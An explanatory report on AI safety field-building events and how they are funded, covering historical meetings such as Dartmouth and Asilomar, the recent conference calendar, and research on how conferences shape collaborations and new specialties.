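# Field-building conferences and retreats in AI safety and other young research fields: what they do and how they are funded

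## What field-building events are and how AI safety came to hold them

A research field is a group of people who work on the same problems, read and criticise each other's results, and roughly agree on what counts as progress. Field-building is work meant to add people, connections, institutions and shared knowledge to a field, rather than to do the research itself. Conferences, workshops and retreats are common forms of field-building, and young fields rely on them heavily. One such field is AI safety, the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

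Young research fields need building because they lack much of what an established field such as chemistry already has. Chemistry has university departments that train and hire chemists, journals that pick out important results, and a clear path from a doctorate to a permanent post. Specialists in the same area mostly know one another, or know whom to ask. In a young field, the people interested work in departments of other subjects, in companies or at home, and may never have heard of each other. They have no obvious journal to publish in, and newcomers who want to work on the problem full time often cannot tell which jobs exist or how to qualify for them. A few organisers can arrange a meeting in months, whereas founding a department takes years.

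Some funders prefer the term "capacity-building". Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, uses it in an open call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The call is for projects that increase the number of careers devoted to these risks, support people already in such careers, and spread knowledge about the work. Coefficient Giving separates these projects from "object-level" work such as technical research, so an academic lab could get money under this call for a workshop, but probably not for its experiments. The funder acknowledges that the line can be fuzzy, and it often is for events, since a workshop that produces a joint paper contributes to both field-building and research.

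### Kinds of event

Organisers use the words conference, workshop and summit loosely, and several meetings fit two of the descriptions below. The important differences are how many people attend, how long the meeting lasts, how people get in, and how much of the timetable the organisers fill in advance.

A large academic conference exists mainly to select, present and publish papers. Thousands of people attend for up to a week. Anyone who pays the fee can usually come, but places on the programme are limited. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a typical one. For its meeting in Montréal on 16–23 February 2027, AAAI set a deadline of 28 July 2026 for full papers, with a first round of rejections on 24 September, a week in October for authors to answer their reviewers, and final decisions on 30 November. The proceedings of its Singapore meeting (AAAI,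 2026) include AI safety work, in a special track on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. But a researcher whose idea is still half-formed at the July deadline has nothing to submit, and attendees mostly see each other from across a lecture hall.

The organisers of an invited workshop start by choosing participants who already have something to contribute. The group, which can range from a couple of dozen people to a couple of hundred, then spends a day or two discussing one theme. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research and hosts events, held such a workshop with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 28 September 2026. *Events* lists it as an invitation-only day for researchers from Harvard, MIT and other universities to look for promising directions in AI safety.

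Participants in a retreat, usually about 15 to 50 people, live in the same place for several days and have much unscheduled time, so a good part of their talking happens at meals and on walks. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a larger meeting of this kind in Puerto Rico (the caption to its group photograph names 79 people). Participants arrived by Friday evening and left after lunch on Monday. The timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists "free play/breakout sessions on the beach" from 1:00 to 3:15 p.m. on both full days.

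At an unconference, the participants propose and lead the sessions. ILIAD, a yearly meeting on the mathematical side of AI alignment, uses this format, which suits a subject where it is still unclear which topics deserve a session. For 2026, its organisers took over Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, for five days in August. In their notice, *Announcing*, they offered free tickets to successful applicants and help with travel to some who needed it.

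One-day summits require the least from attendees. The registration page for the *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, in Oxford on 14 May 2026, invited people of all backgrounds "regardless of your prior research experience". Entry was free and first come, first served, with no limit on online attendance. The day consisted of half-hour talks and two panels, with posters in the breaks and a party afterwards. An event like this can reach people the organisers wouldn't have known to invite, but each of them spends only a few hours with the other people there.

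### From Dartmouth to Asilomar

AI began, by the usual account, with a small meeting. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, asked for ten people to spend two months of the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The project was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and thought a significant advance on one or more such problems was possible "if a carefully selected group of scientists work on it together for a summer". Their plan had much in common with later field-building events, including a hand-picked group and a long stretch of shared time.

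Molecular biologists instead used a meeting to decide which experiments their field should allow. In the early 1970s they were learning to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured on his plans at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, in 1971, and about eighty people then discussed the hazards over beer until midnight. The concern spread to more scientists in June 1973 at a Gordon Research Conference, one of a long-running series of small scientific meetings.

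In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they called for a meeting to discuss the risks and a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment. The first was putting antibiotic resistance genes into bacteria that did not already have them. The second was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Three working groups, on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, prepared for the meeting, which was held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Trust in Science* reports that the scientists there refined the moratorium and partly lifted it. Asilomar has since become the standard example of researchers meeting to govern their own work before governments did.

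Forty years later, the Future of Life Institute followed both precedents at its first conference, held in Puerto Rico. The stated goal was to identify research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The scientific organising committee included three founders of the AI company DeepMind and university researchers such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The institute kept the press out and promised that no one's remarks would be shared outside the conference without permission. Sessions ranged from economics and law to whether an "intelligence explosion", a runaway self-improvement of AI, was science or fiction.

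The meeting produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. Galef (2015) reported in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Elon Musk, who had spoken there, gave the Institute $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial, and that grant applications would open on 22 January, less than three weeks after the meeting ended.

By January 2017 the grant holders had results to present, and the Institute brought them together at Asilomar, where the biologists had met. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes two days of talks by grant holders, on topics from value learning (getting an AI system to infer what people want) to governance, followed by two and a half days with a wider group of economists, lawyers, philosophers and heads of technology firms. Open Philanthropy was among the sponsors. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director took part, counted 150 participants.

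The larger meeting, at Asilomar, also produced a list of principles for AI. The organisers drafted the list from existing reports and surveyed attendees about it beforehand. At the meeting, small groups revised the draft, sometimes writing several versions of the same principle, and everyone then voted on each version. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that the final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. A threshold that high favours statements broad enough for nearly everyone to accept, and some who signed still had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but he worried that the principle would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses.

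### The AI safety calendar in 2025 and 2026

The Institute met again in Puerto Rico in 2019. Other hosts have since begun holding meetings too, and the field now has one almost every month instead of every second year.

FAR.AI is the busiest of these hosts. Its Alignment Workshops began in San Francisco in February 2023 with 80 machine learning researchers. According to its list *Past Events*, most have been held just before or alongside NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three big yearly machine learning conferences, when many of the people it wants to attend are already in the same city. The subject matter has widened over time. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists two officials of the EU's AI Office on the programme, alongside researchers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and on oversight. FAR.AI also runs meetings with a narrower focus. ControlConf, which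 met in London in March 2025 and in Berkeley in April 2026, is about AI control, ways to limit the damage an AI system can do even if it is working against its users. A conference in Washington for policymakers and technical experts drew more than 150 people in 2025 and, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026*, over 200 the next year.

The conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is closer to the academic model. Researchers submit papers, and AAAI Press handles the proceedings. The first meeting was at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, just before governments held the AI Action Summit in the city, according to ICT4Peace, which attended. The second was at UNESCO's building. Speakers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to DFKI's *IASEAI'2026 Conference*, and Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated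 AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reported that the researchers came from 65 countries.

The Curve, a yearly weekend conference hosted at Lighthaven by the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, draws a much more mixed group. According to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve*, the organisers choose invitees to mix views and spheres of influence, with accelerationists (who want AI to develop faster) beside safety advocates and technology executives beside labour leaders. They encourage everyone to skip sessions in favour of conversation. The first edition, in 2024, brought together 220 people. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) gives a planned attendance of 250 for the second, but 350 came, according to Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, guessed that the median age of the AI company staff and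 researchers there was around 30.

ILIAD has grown more slowly. *Announcing ILIAD2* gave a target of 100 or more attendees for 2025, and the organisers set a higher one for 2026.

| Event | Date and place | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IASEAI, first conference | 6–7 February 2025, Paris | – | ICT4Peace |
| Alignment Workshop | 23 April 2025, Singapore | – | *Past Events* |
| ILIAD | 25–29 August 2025, Berkeley | over 100 expected | *Announcing ILIAD2* |
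| The Curve | 3–5 October 2025, Berkeley | 350 | Second Thoughts |
| Alignment Workshop | 1–2 December 2025, San Diego | – | *Past Events* |
| IASEAI, second conference | 24–26 February 2026, Paris | over 800 | Forbes |
| Alignment Workshop | 2–3 March 2026, London | over 200 | *London Alignment Workshop 2026* |
| Technical AI Safety Conference | 14 May 2026, Oxford | room for 300 | Technical AI Safety Conference |
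| Alignment Workshop | 6 July 2026, Seoul | – | *Past Events* |
| ILIAD | 3–7 August 2026, Berkeley | 150–200 expected | *Announcing* |
| The Curve | 2–4 October 2026, Berkeley | "a few hundred" | Pariser |

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes, also has its own events. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the large EA Global conferences and supports regional ones called EAGx, as well as smaller, cheaper EA Summits run by local groups. Coefficient Giving accepts funding applications for events at any time and lists FAR.AI's 2023 workshop in New Orleans as one it has funded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI safety.

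### What organisers expect from them

Hosts and funders expect these events to do four things. The one they cite most often is connecting researchers with each other and with people who can use their work. Coefficient Giving is especially keen on events that introduce experienced professionals to newcomers, or that bring together groups with differing views of AI's risks. Its example is a joint conference for the AI safety and AI ethics fields.

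Events are also meant to settle what the field is about and what its members have in common. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute said the purpose of the Asilomar meeting was to find out the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". Researchers in a newer specialty may simply want a place to meet because they have not had one.

People who meet at these events also start projects together. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop in San Francisco on verifying how companies develop AI. According to *Past Events*, the aim was to pick out the most promising technical approaches and "spark concrete collaborations".

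Finally, these events are expected to recruit people into the field. *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026) advertised a two-day event at ETH Zurich in November 2026 as a chance to meet more than 30 organisations, and reported that 80% of the previous year's participants had left with concrete next steps for a career in AI safety.

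## How meetings lead researchers to work together

Economists and management scholars have studied how meetings connect researchers, mostly in medicine, biology and political science. Their explanation starts with search costs, the time and effort a researcher spends finding a suitable collaborator and judging whether working together would be worthwhile.

### Why good collaborators are hard to find

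A researcher looking for a partner for a new project can look up what other people have published, but those papers describe work from a year or more ago. She can't look up what someone wants to do next, whether he has time this year, what money or equipment he could bring, or whether the two of them would get on. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, argue that if this information is hard to collect, researchers will miss partners who would have suited them. Scientists mostly work with people they already know at their own institution, in a similar area.

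A meeting makes the first step in the search for a collaborator much easier. The organisers have already picked out people with related interests and brought them together with time to spare. Two strangers can find out over coffee whether they can help each other, perhaps because one mentions an unpublished result or a problem she is stuck on and the other knows something useful. If they can't, they have lost only ten minutes. Some of these pairs stay in touch, fewer start a project, and fewer still finish a paper, so even a very useful meeting should turn only a tiny share of its possible pairs into collaborators.

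*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) describes a collaboration that began at a conference in 2013. The cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny present their work on chromosomes in dividing cells. He became convinced that his laboratory's bench methods could improve their computer models, and approached them after the talk. The three laboratories published the resulting work in *Science* in 2018.

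It is hard to know how typical this is, or whether Earnshaw would have met the other two anyway. People looking for collaborators are probably keener to go to conferences, and old co-authors often go to the same one. An organiser who counts the joint projects that follow an event will therefore include many that would have happened without it. A fair estimate requires a comparison group of similar people who did not meet.

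### Ninety minutes in the same room

Boudreau and his colleagues created such a group by building an experiment into a grant competition at Harvard Medical School. The school offered up to $800,000, mostly as pilot grants of $50,000, for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Such projects need someone who understands the scanners and someone who understands the disease, and these are usually different people. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012, and about 400 researchers did.

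The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of three evenings, as far as their schedules allowed, and then to one of four rooms of 28 to 43 people. Every participant had a poster with short answers to three questions: what is your question, why does it matter, and what does your research need to succeed? Half the room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants from all three evenings, so sharing a room added only the chance to talk there.

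Applications were due on 8 March, about five weeks later, and each needed at least two investigators. Of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms, 33 (0.16%) applied together, compared with 19 (0.28%) of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that sharing a room raised the rate by 75%, about a third of the increase associated with working in the same hospital. Having already written a paper together mattered far more than sharing a room or working in the same hospital.

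If the same-room pairs had applied together at the same rate as the different-room pairs, about 11 of them would have done so, which means the effect was only roughly eight extra pairs. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase. But their main estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and an interval calculated from the rounded figures in their results table would just include zero. The experiment is good evidence that the effect is positive, but it doesn't measure its size precisely.

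The 75% estimate also compares pairs who shared a room with pairs who didn't, rather than people who attended with people who stayed at home. Pairs from different rooms could still meet in a 15-minute break and had the booklet afterwards, so the effect of the whole event could be larger than 75%. But merely attending on the same evening made no significant difference to who applied together, and neither did having neighbouring posters.

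Most of the gain went to people who already had a lot in common. Of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together, 11 worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, compared with 9 of the 33 other pairs who did. Sharing a room had no detectable effect for researchers from different clinical areas. Pairs of one imaging expert and one clinician, the combination that the competition most needed, gained no more than other pairs. Perhaps people with a shared background turn a short conversation into a plan more quickly. Specialists may also meet interesting people from other areas but conclude that moving into a new area would take too much effort. Reviewers scored the applications from same-room pairs no higher than the rest.

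A joint application is only the start of a collaboration, so Lane and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the first study, followed the participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. Each participant had worn an electronic badge that logged a conversation when two people faced each other at close range for at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, leaving 306 people and 15,817 pairs who had attended on the same evening. The badges logged a conversation for 7.8% of those pairs.

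On average, pairs who had shared a room published no more papers together over the six years than pairs who had not. Lane and colleagues did find a gain among pairs whose fields partly overlapped, for instance when one person's proposal covered both neurology and endocrinology and the other's covered only neurology. They estimate that talking led such a pair to write 1.2 more joint papers. But only 1.9% of the pairs, around 300, fell into this group, and the confidence interval runs from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more. *Engineering Serendipity* (2019), an earlier draft based on the same 15,817 pairs, reported that similarity had no direct effect on joint papers. The gain needs to be replicated elsewhere before organisers rely on it, because it appeared only after a change in the analysis and in so small a group.

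Conversation may also have reduced citations between some researchers in the same field, since same-field pairs who had talked later cited each other less than other pairs did. Lane and colleagues think the reason is rivalry, because people who compete for the same grants and discoveries have a motive to play down each other's work once they learn how close their projects are. They did not interview the scientists about this. The estimated size of the effect is also hard to believe, since their model has same-field pairs going from 0.9 citations to minus 2.2, which is impossible. A simpler comparison, by room alone, gives a more plausible drop of about 0.4 citations per same-field pair, which is still statistically significant.

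A meeting can influence what researchers work on even when they never write anything together. Lane and colleagues used the standard keywords that medical librarians assign to papers to see when one scientist in a pair took up topics that the other had worked on before. For pairs with a moderate number of topics in common, a conversation nearly doubled the share of later keywords that came from the other scientist's earlier work, from 4.1% to 7.7%. That amounts to about six new keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has.

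### Whole conferences

The Harvard researchers all belonged to one university system and had a grant to apply for. At most conferences, neither is true. Randomising who goes to a conference is difficult, but in 2012 the weather had nearly the same effect.

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. Around 3,000 people had been due to present. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Campos, de Leon and McQuillin used the published programme to identify who would have attended. They measured how often these people later wrote papers together and compared this with the association's three previous meetings. To account for changes in the discipline over the same years, they subtracted the change at the Midwest Political Science Association's conference, a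 similar meeting held each April that went ahead as normal in 2012.

The cancellation reduced a participant's chance of later writing with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. Times Higher Education's *Conference cancellations could have ‘big impact’ on research* reports the same result as an increase, from 13.2% to 15.6%, for people who attended. The magazine also reported that 76 papers were never published, but the study's figure of 76 is for pairs of collaborators, and it isn't clear that those people wrote any less. Campos and colleagues found no significant fall in participants' total output, and some signs that they wrote with other people instead.

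The lost collaborations were between people at different institutions, mostly people presenting on the same broad theme. This fits the search-cost explanation, since colleagues in one department can talk at any time. The papers that people on the cancelled programme did write together appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average, which suggests that a conference also helps people find better-suited partners. Campos and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that papers scheduled for the cancelled meeting became five percentage points less likely to be cited within two years.

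More surprisingly, the cancellation had no detectable effect on pairs who were due to appear in the same session and would have heard each other's papers. Perhaps they already knew each other's work, or could find it easily from the programme. A panel session with four papers and a discussant may also leave little time for the conversations that lead to joint work.

The study has some weaknesses. The programme lists every co-author of a paper, including some who never planned to travel, which probably makes the estimate too low. The meeting is also a major hiring event for political scientists, and the hurricane cancelled the job interviews as well as the talks. Campos and colleagues found little sign that the lost interviews explained their results. Because the study relies on a single hurricane, anything else that affected that year's participants but not the Midwest group would distort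 the comparison.

Gordon Research Conferences are closer to the small meetings that young fields favour than a conference with thousands of attendees is. Each lasts a week at a remote site, with 80 to 150 scientists, a single series of talks and free afternoons for informal activities. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. They matched each attendee with one or two scientists who did not attend but had similar research topics, experience and publication records.

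Attendees collaborated more with one another, but not significantly more overall. Those who had never written with anyone else at the conference increased their collaborations with fellow attendees by 9.4%, compared with the matched scientists. The increase was 19.5% for those who already had a co-author there, so part of the benefit of a conference is that it keeps existing partnerships going. Junior researchers, whose first paper was at most ten years old, were 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other attendees. The 18 life scientists whom Chai and Freeman interviewed considered conversations outside the sessions very important. One first heard about microRNAs in a train station on the way to a conference, well before there were publications on them.

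The matched scientists are a less convincing comparison group than the people whose conference a hurricane cancelled. Two biologists can have identical records while only one wants new collaborators, and that one is more likely to apply. Chai and Freeman had hoped to compare attendees with people who were accepted and didn't come, but couldn't get the data. They instead predicted attendance from distance to the venue, years of experience and similarity to the typical attendee, and used the prediction in place of actual attendance. This works only if those three factors affect collaboration solely through attendance, which is doubtful, especially for experience. Among people with no earlier ties, attendance appears to increase collaborations by 9.4% with this correction, but to multiply them by 10.5 without it. When Chai and Freeman pooled everyone, with and without earlier ties, they found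 no significant effect on collaboration between attendees.

Together, the cancelled meeting and the Harvard experiment are reasonable evidence that meetings change who works with whom. The Gordon results support the same conclusion but add less evidence than their large sample might suggest. There is much less evidence that meetings increase the total amount of research.

### What the rates would mean for a meeting of 100

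The Harvard percentages are small, but they apply to pairs of attendees, and a meeting of 100 people has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. At 0.16%, about 8 of these pairs would apply for a grant together. At 0.28%, about 14 would.

On these figures, the meeting added about six joint applications, which is the difference between the two numbers. An organiser who surveyed attendees afterwards and credited the meeting with all 14 would be claiming more than twice that number. The confidence interval given by Boudreau and colleagues means the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about nine.

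The calculation also assumes that 100 people can meet each other as easily as the 28 to 43 in a Harvard room. A room of 35 contains 595 pairs, and the same two rates would give about 1 and 1.7 joint applications. Doubling a meeting from 100 people to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but nobody has four times as many conversations, so the rate per pair ought to fall as meetings grow. At the political scientists' 2009 meeting, which had about 4,000 people on the programme, only around 6 in every 100,000 possible pairs later wrote together. However, fields differ in how often people collaborate, and the two studies measured different things.

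The Harvard rates may not carry over to AI safety, because many of the field's researchers already know each other and often post unfinished work online, where anyone can read and criticise it. Two people who have commented on each other's drafts for a year will learn less from a coffee break together. But Harvard's researchers could also learn about each other in other ways. They worked within a few miles of each other and could look each other up in a searchable database, and sharing a room still seemed to help.

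The money is probably a bigger difference. Everyone at the Harvard symposia had come because of a grant, had five weeks to apply, and needed at least one partner. Without a deadline, researchers can easily have a promising conversation and never follow it up. Most AI safety events offer no similar grant, although the Future of Life Institute came close in 2015, when it opened a grant programme within three weeks of its Puerto Rico meeting.

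The effect could be larger for some people in AI safety than it was at Harvard. A student in a country with no AI safety group, or an official who has just started working on AI policy, may know hardly anyone in the field, and so have much more trouble finding a collaborator than a doctor looking for one in the next hospital. The results for junior biologists, and for political scientists at different institutions, suggest that such people have the most to gain. Someone attending her fifth Alignment Workshop may find few new collaborators, though she may still get useful advice or a job offer. Counting joint applications and papers misses these benefits, which is one reason CEA counts connections in its surveys instead.

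### Meeting online

Online meetings remove the cost of travel and admit people who could not attend in person. If the only obstacle to working together were not knowing who else is in the field, online events should do nearly as well as physical ones, for much less money.

*The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) compares papers published before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. With the move to remote work, scientists formed more partnerships over long distances and between institutions, but the impact of their collaborations fell. The authors suspect that remote contact is a poor substitute for the creativity and chance encounters of meeting face to face. Their data cover research in general rather than conferences, and the pandemic disrupted science in many other ways, so the loss of in-person meetings can be at most part of the explanation.

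Researchers' opinions lean towards meeting in person, largely because of networking. In *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects*, early-career researchers who wanted only face-to-face conferences left 223 comments. Networking was the advantage they named most often, appearing in 84 of the comments. They also complained that online audiences are distracted and that it is hard to pay attention without getting away from ordinary work. Interviewees in *Changing landscape of medical conferences* also gave meeting people, forming new collaborations and keeping up to date as main reasons to attend in person.

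The organisers of Halo21, a virtual physics meeting, however, argue in *A Practical Guide to Hosting a Virtual Conference* (2025) that online meetings can energise a scientific community, possibly even more than traditional ones. They were judging their own event, and the early-career researchers were judging events they happened to have attended. None of these studies randomly assigned people to meet online or in person, which would be necessary to settle the question.

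Boudreau and colleagues make a distinction that may reconcile the two sides. Researchers can do much of the work remotely once they have agreed on a project, but choosing a partner seems to depend more on meeting in person. If so, a field with a small budget might do best to fund one in-person meeting and let the resulting teams continue online.

### Arranging who talks to whom

These studies give organisers limited guidance on planning a programme. The clearest lesson is that putting people in the same audience isn't enough. Political scientists scheduled for the same session gained no detectable benefit from it. The useful part of the evening at Harvard was the 90 minutes people spent talking in small rooms.

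The Harvard format fell between assigned conversations and free mingling. The organisers assigned participants to rooms and gave everyone something short to read about everyone else, but participants chose whom to approach. Neither Boudreau's team nor Lane's compared this format with an ordinary drinks reception or a schedule of one-to-one meetings. The closest evidence comes from Scialog, a series of three-day conferences with assigned discussion groups. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) and *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) link those groups to the teams that later formed.

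Assignment is probably more worthwhile at larger meetings. At a retreat for 30 people, each participant can meet most of the other 29 without help over several days of shared meals. At a conference of 100, spending 15 minutes with each of the other 99 would take almost 25 hours, so people have to choose whom to meet, and without help many will choose those they already know. An organiser who wants new partnerships can put existing co-authors in different groups for part of the day. But the Gordon results are a reason not to separate them all the time, because the conference may be the main chance for collaborators who live far apart to work in the same room.

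The evidence is less clear on how similar the people in a group should be. Pairs from the same clinical area benefited more in the Harvard applications, pairs with a partial overlap did slightly better in the later publications, and the political scientists gained most within a broad theme. People with very little in common did not benefit much in any of the three. Organisers could sensibly start by grouping attendees by the problem they work on, then mix institutions and levels of experience within each group. Joint projects are probably the wrong thing to expect from an event with a guest list as mixed as The Curve's.

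Written introductions are cheap and easy to copy. The Harvard posters allowed only 300 characters per answer, and readers could see straight away from the third answer, about what the research needed, whether they could help. An organiser can collect such answers in the application form. A small fund for joint projects, with a deadline a few weeks after the event, would copy another part of the Harvard set-up. However, the experiment can't show how much the money contributed, because everyone there could apply for it.

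All of this takes time that participants could spend on research, and Boudreau and colleagues decline to say whether such events are worthwhile overall. In their study, about 400 people each spent an hour and a half in the breakout rooms and produced about eight extra joint applications. That is roughly 75 hours of researchers' time per extra application, not counting travel, preparation or the time of the staff who ran the evenings.

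## How meetings define a new field and who belongs to it

Joint papers and grant applications measure a meeting's effect on pairs of researchers. A field also needs its members to agree on which problems are worth solving, what terms to use for them, and, to some extent, whose work deserves attention. Sociologists of science have studied how groups reach this agreement, usually by following one group for years or reconstructing its history. Unlike the Harvard experiment, these studies can't quantify the effect of a meeting, but they show what can happen when the same people keep meeting.

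### From scattered work to a recognised specialty

In *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (2017), Hackett, Parker and colleagues describe how new specialties usually form. Researchers in several places begin work on similar problems without knowing about each other, and publish in the journals of different disciplines. Through those papers they slowly discover their common interests. They start to correspond and meet, which gives them more to argue about, and the arguments lead to a rough consensus on problems, definitions, techniques and findings. Eventually they share what the Polish biologist Ludwik Fleck called a "thought style", a common way of seeing a subject and judging work on it. By then outsiders may struggle to understand the members, so the specialty has a boundary even if nobody intended one. If the group keeps growing, it founds associations, conferences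 and journals, but it rarely becomes a discipline of its own.

A well-known example is the phage group, an informal network of mid-twentieth-century biologists around Max Delbrück. They used bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, as a simple system for studying heredity. In 1944 they agreed to concentrate on the same few viruses so that laboratories could compare their results. A summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, introduced newcomers to the group's methods and to how its members liked to have fun, and former students took both back to their own universities.

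Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the phage group to explain the origins of molecular biology. In his account, a few people with a shared approach grew into a network, then into clusters of teachers and students at particular institutions, and finally into a specialty. Hackett and colleagues credit Mullins and a co-author with the idea that small, emotionally intense "coherent groups" are the main source of scientific change, and that larger networks form around them.

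Most such groups fail. In Mullins's later, more general model, as Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* summarises it, success depends on whether the group has a research programme. A successful cluster then breaks up because its students do well independently and the approach outgrows a single institution. By this reasoning, researchers who meet every summer but never agree on a programme are unlikely to become a specialty.

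A new field may need more than a good programme. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) compares new specialties to social movements, because both are organised efforts to change something against resistance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the earliest AI safety organisations, later interviewed Frickel about the theory. The interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), lists the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to start when high-status researchers are unhappy with the mainstream. It is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as funding and jobs, if its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and if they present their ideas in terms that matter to others in the field.

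Meetings most obviously help a field reach recruits, but they can help with the other conditions too. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico gave AI safety both money and the visible support of established professors, and it had a stated goal that few AI researchers would object to.

Frickel told MIRI that the scientific ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances, and that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. He also admitted that researchers can learn little from case studies alone, the usual evidence in this area, about why movements arise in some places and not others. Frickel and Gross included failures among their examples, but sociologists have more reason to study groups that became famous. Nobody knows how many other groups met just as often and were forgotten.

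### Island time

The most detailed study of small scientific retreats is about the Resilience Alliance, a group of environmental scientists who studied how ecosystems, and the societies that depend on them, respond to shocks. According to Parker (2025), in *Case Study and Methods*, its leader, the ecologist C. S. "Buzz" Holling, used methods he had already developed for getting creative work out of a group. Members called their retreats "island time". A small, invited group would spend a short, intense period together somewhere remote, sometimes on an island.

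*Island Time, the Resilience Alliance and Scientific Change* (2012), a study by the sociologists John Parker and Edward Hackett, reports that the Alliance's retreats produced solidarity and enthusiasm as well as ideas. These feelings helped members come up with original work quickly and cope with other ecologists, who judged the new claims by traditional theories and were often unsympathetic.

Hackett and colleagues describe in more detail how trust develops at synthesis centres, which bring together five to fifteen scientists, policymakers and practitioners for several days to work on one problem. Many participants at first resist working with people from other disciplines and professions, but close contact and a common purpose gradually reduce this resistance. As trust grows, the group can alternate between proposing ideas and criticising them, which is difficult for strangers who are trying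 not to look foolish. Hackett and colleagues say that such groups do in several days what takes others months or years. They base this claim on their own earlier research on the centres, not on an experiment like the one at Harvard.

Lowering search costs is most useful to people who haven't met, whereas island time depended on bringing the same people back. An organiser who wants new partnerships therefore needs many newcomers, while one who wants to form a specialty needs many of last year's participants to return. At a retreat for 30 people, every returning guest takes a newcomer's place.

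### ILIAD tries to start a journal

In 2021 AI safety still had no conference of its own. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), it appeared in workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) quotes guidance from NeurIPS and ICLR that good workshops have "helped crystallize common problems", and recommends that the big conferences add the topics of successful workshops to their calls for papers. Much AI safety research has since found a place at machine learning conferences.

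Most mathematical and conceptual work on alignment appears on two websites, the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, or circulates in private, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025). Some academics consider this work sloppy and prone to reinventing existing results, while some alignment researchers think academia is slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face hard problems. ILIAD's organisers find substantial truth in many of these complaints and wanted a venue that would bring the two groups together. They had noticed that an initial conference followed by a journal had helped several earlier fields, including game theory and cybernetics.

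The organisers tested the idea at the first ILIAD, which drew about 120 people to Lighthaven from 28 August to 3 September 2024. They worried mainly that too few people would submit papers, but enough did, and they were happy with the overall quality of the nine workshop papers they published.

The reviewing went less well. Each person who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, so many people judged work outside their expertise. It was hard to apply a consistent standard. The job was also not the main priority of the people doing it, and the first issue took more than eight months to appear. The organisers called the delay "silly", especially in a field where many people expect very powerful AI soon.

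For the second issue, linked to the 2025 meeting, the organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months. They planned to post submissions publicly and let anyone review them. Reviewers and authors would discuss each paper privately, to encourage honesty, and one reviewer would then write a public abstract assessing the paper's value. Reviewers would earn about $200 for a useful review and about $400 for an exceptional one. The organisers expected around 25 submissions, so two useful reviews of each would cost roughly $10,000 in total.

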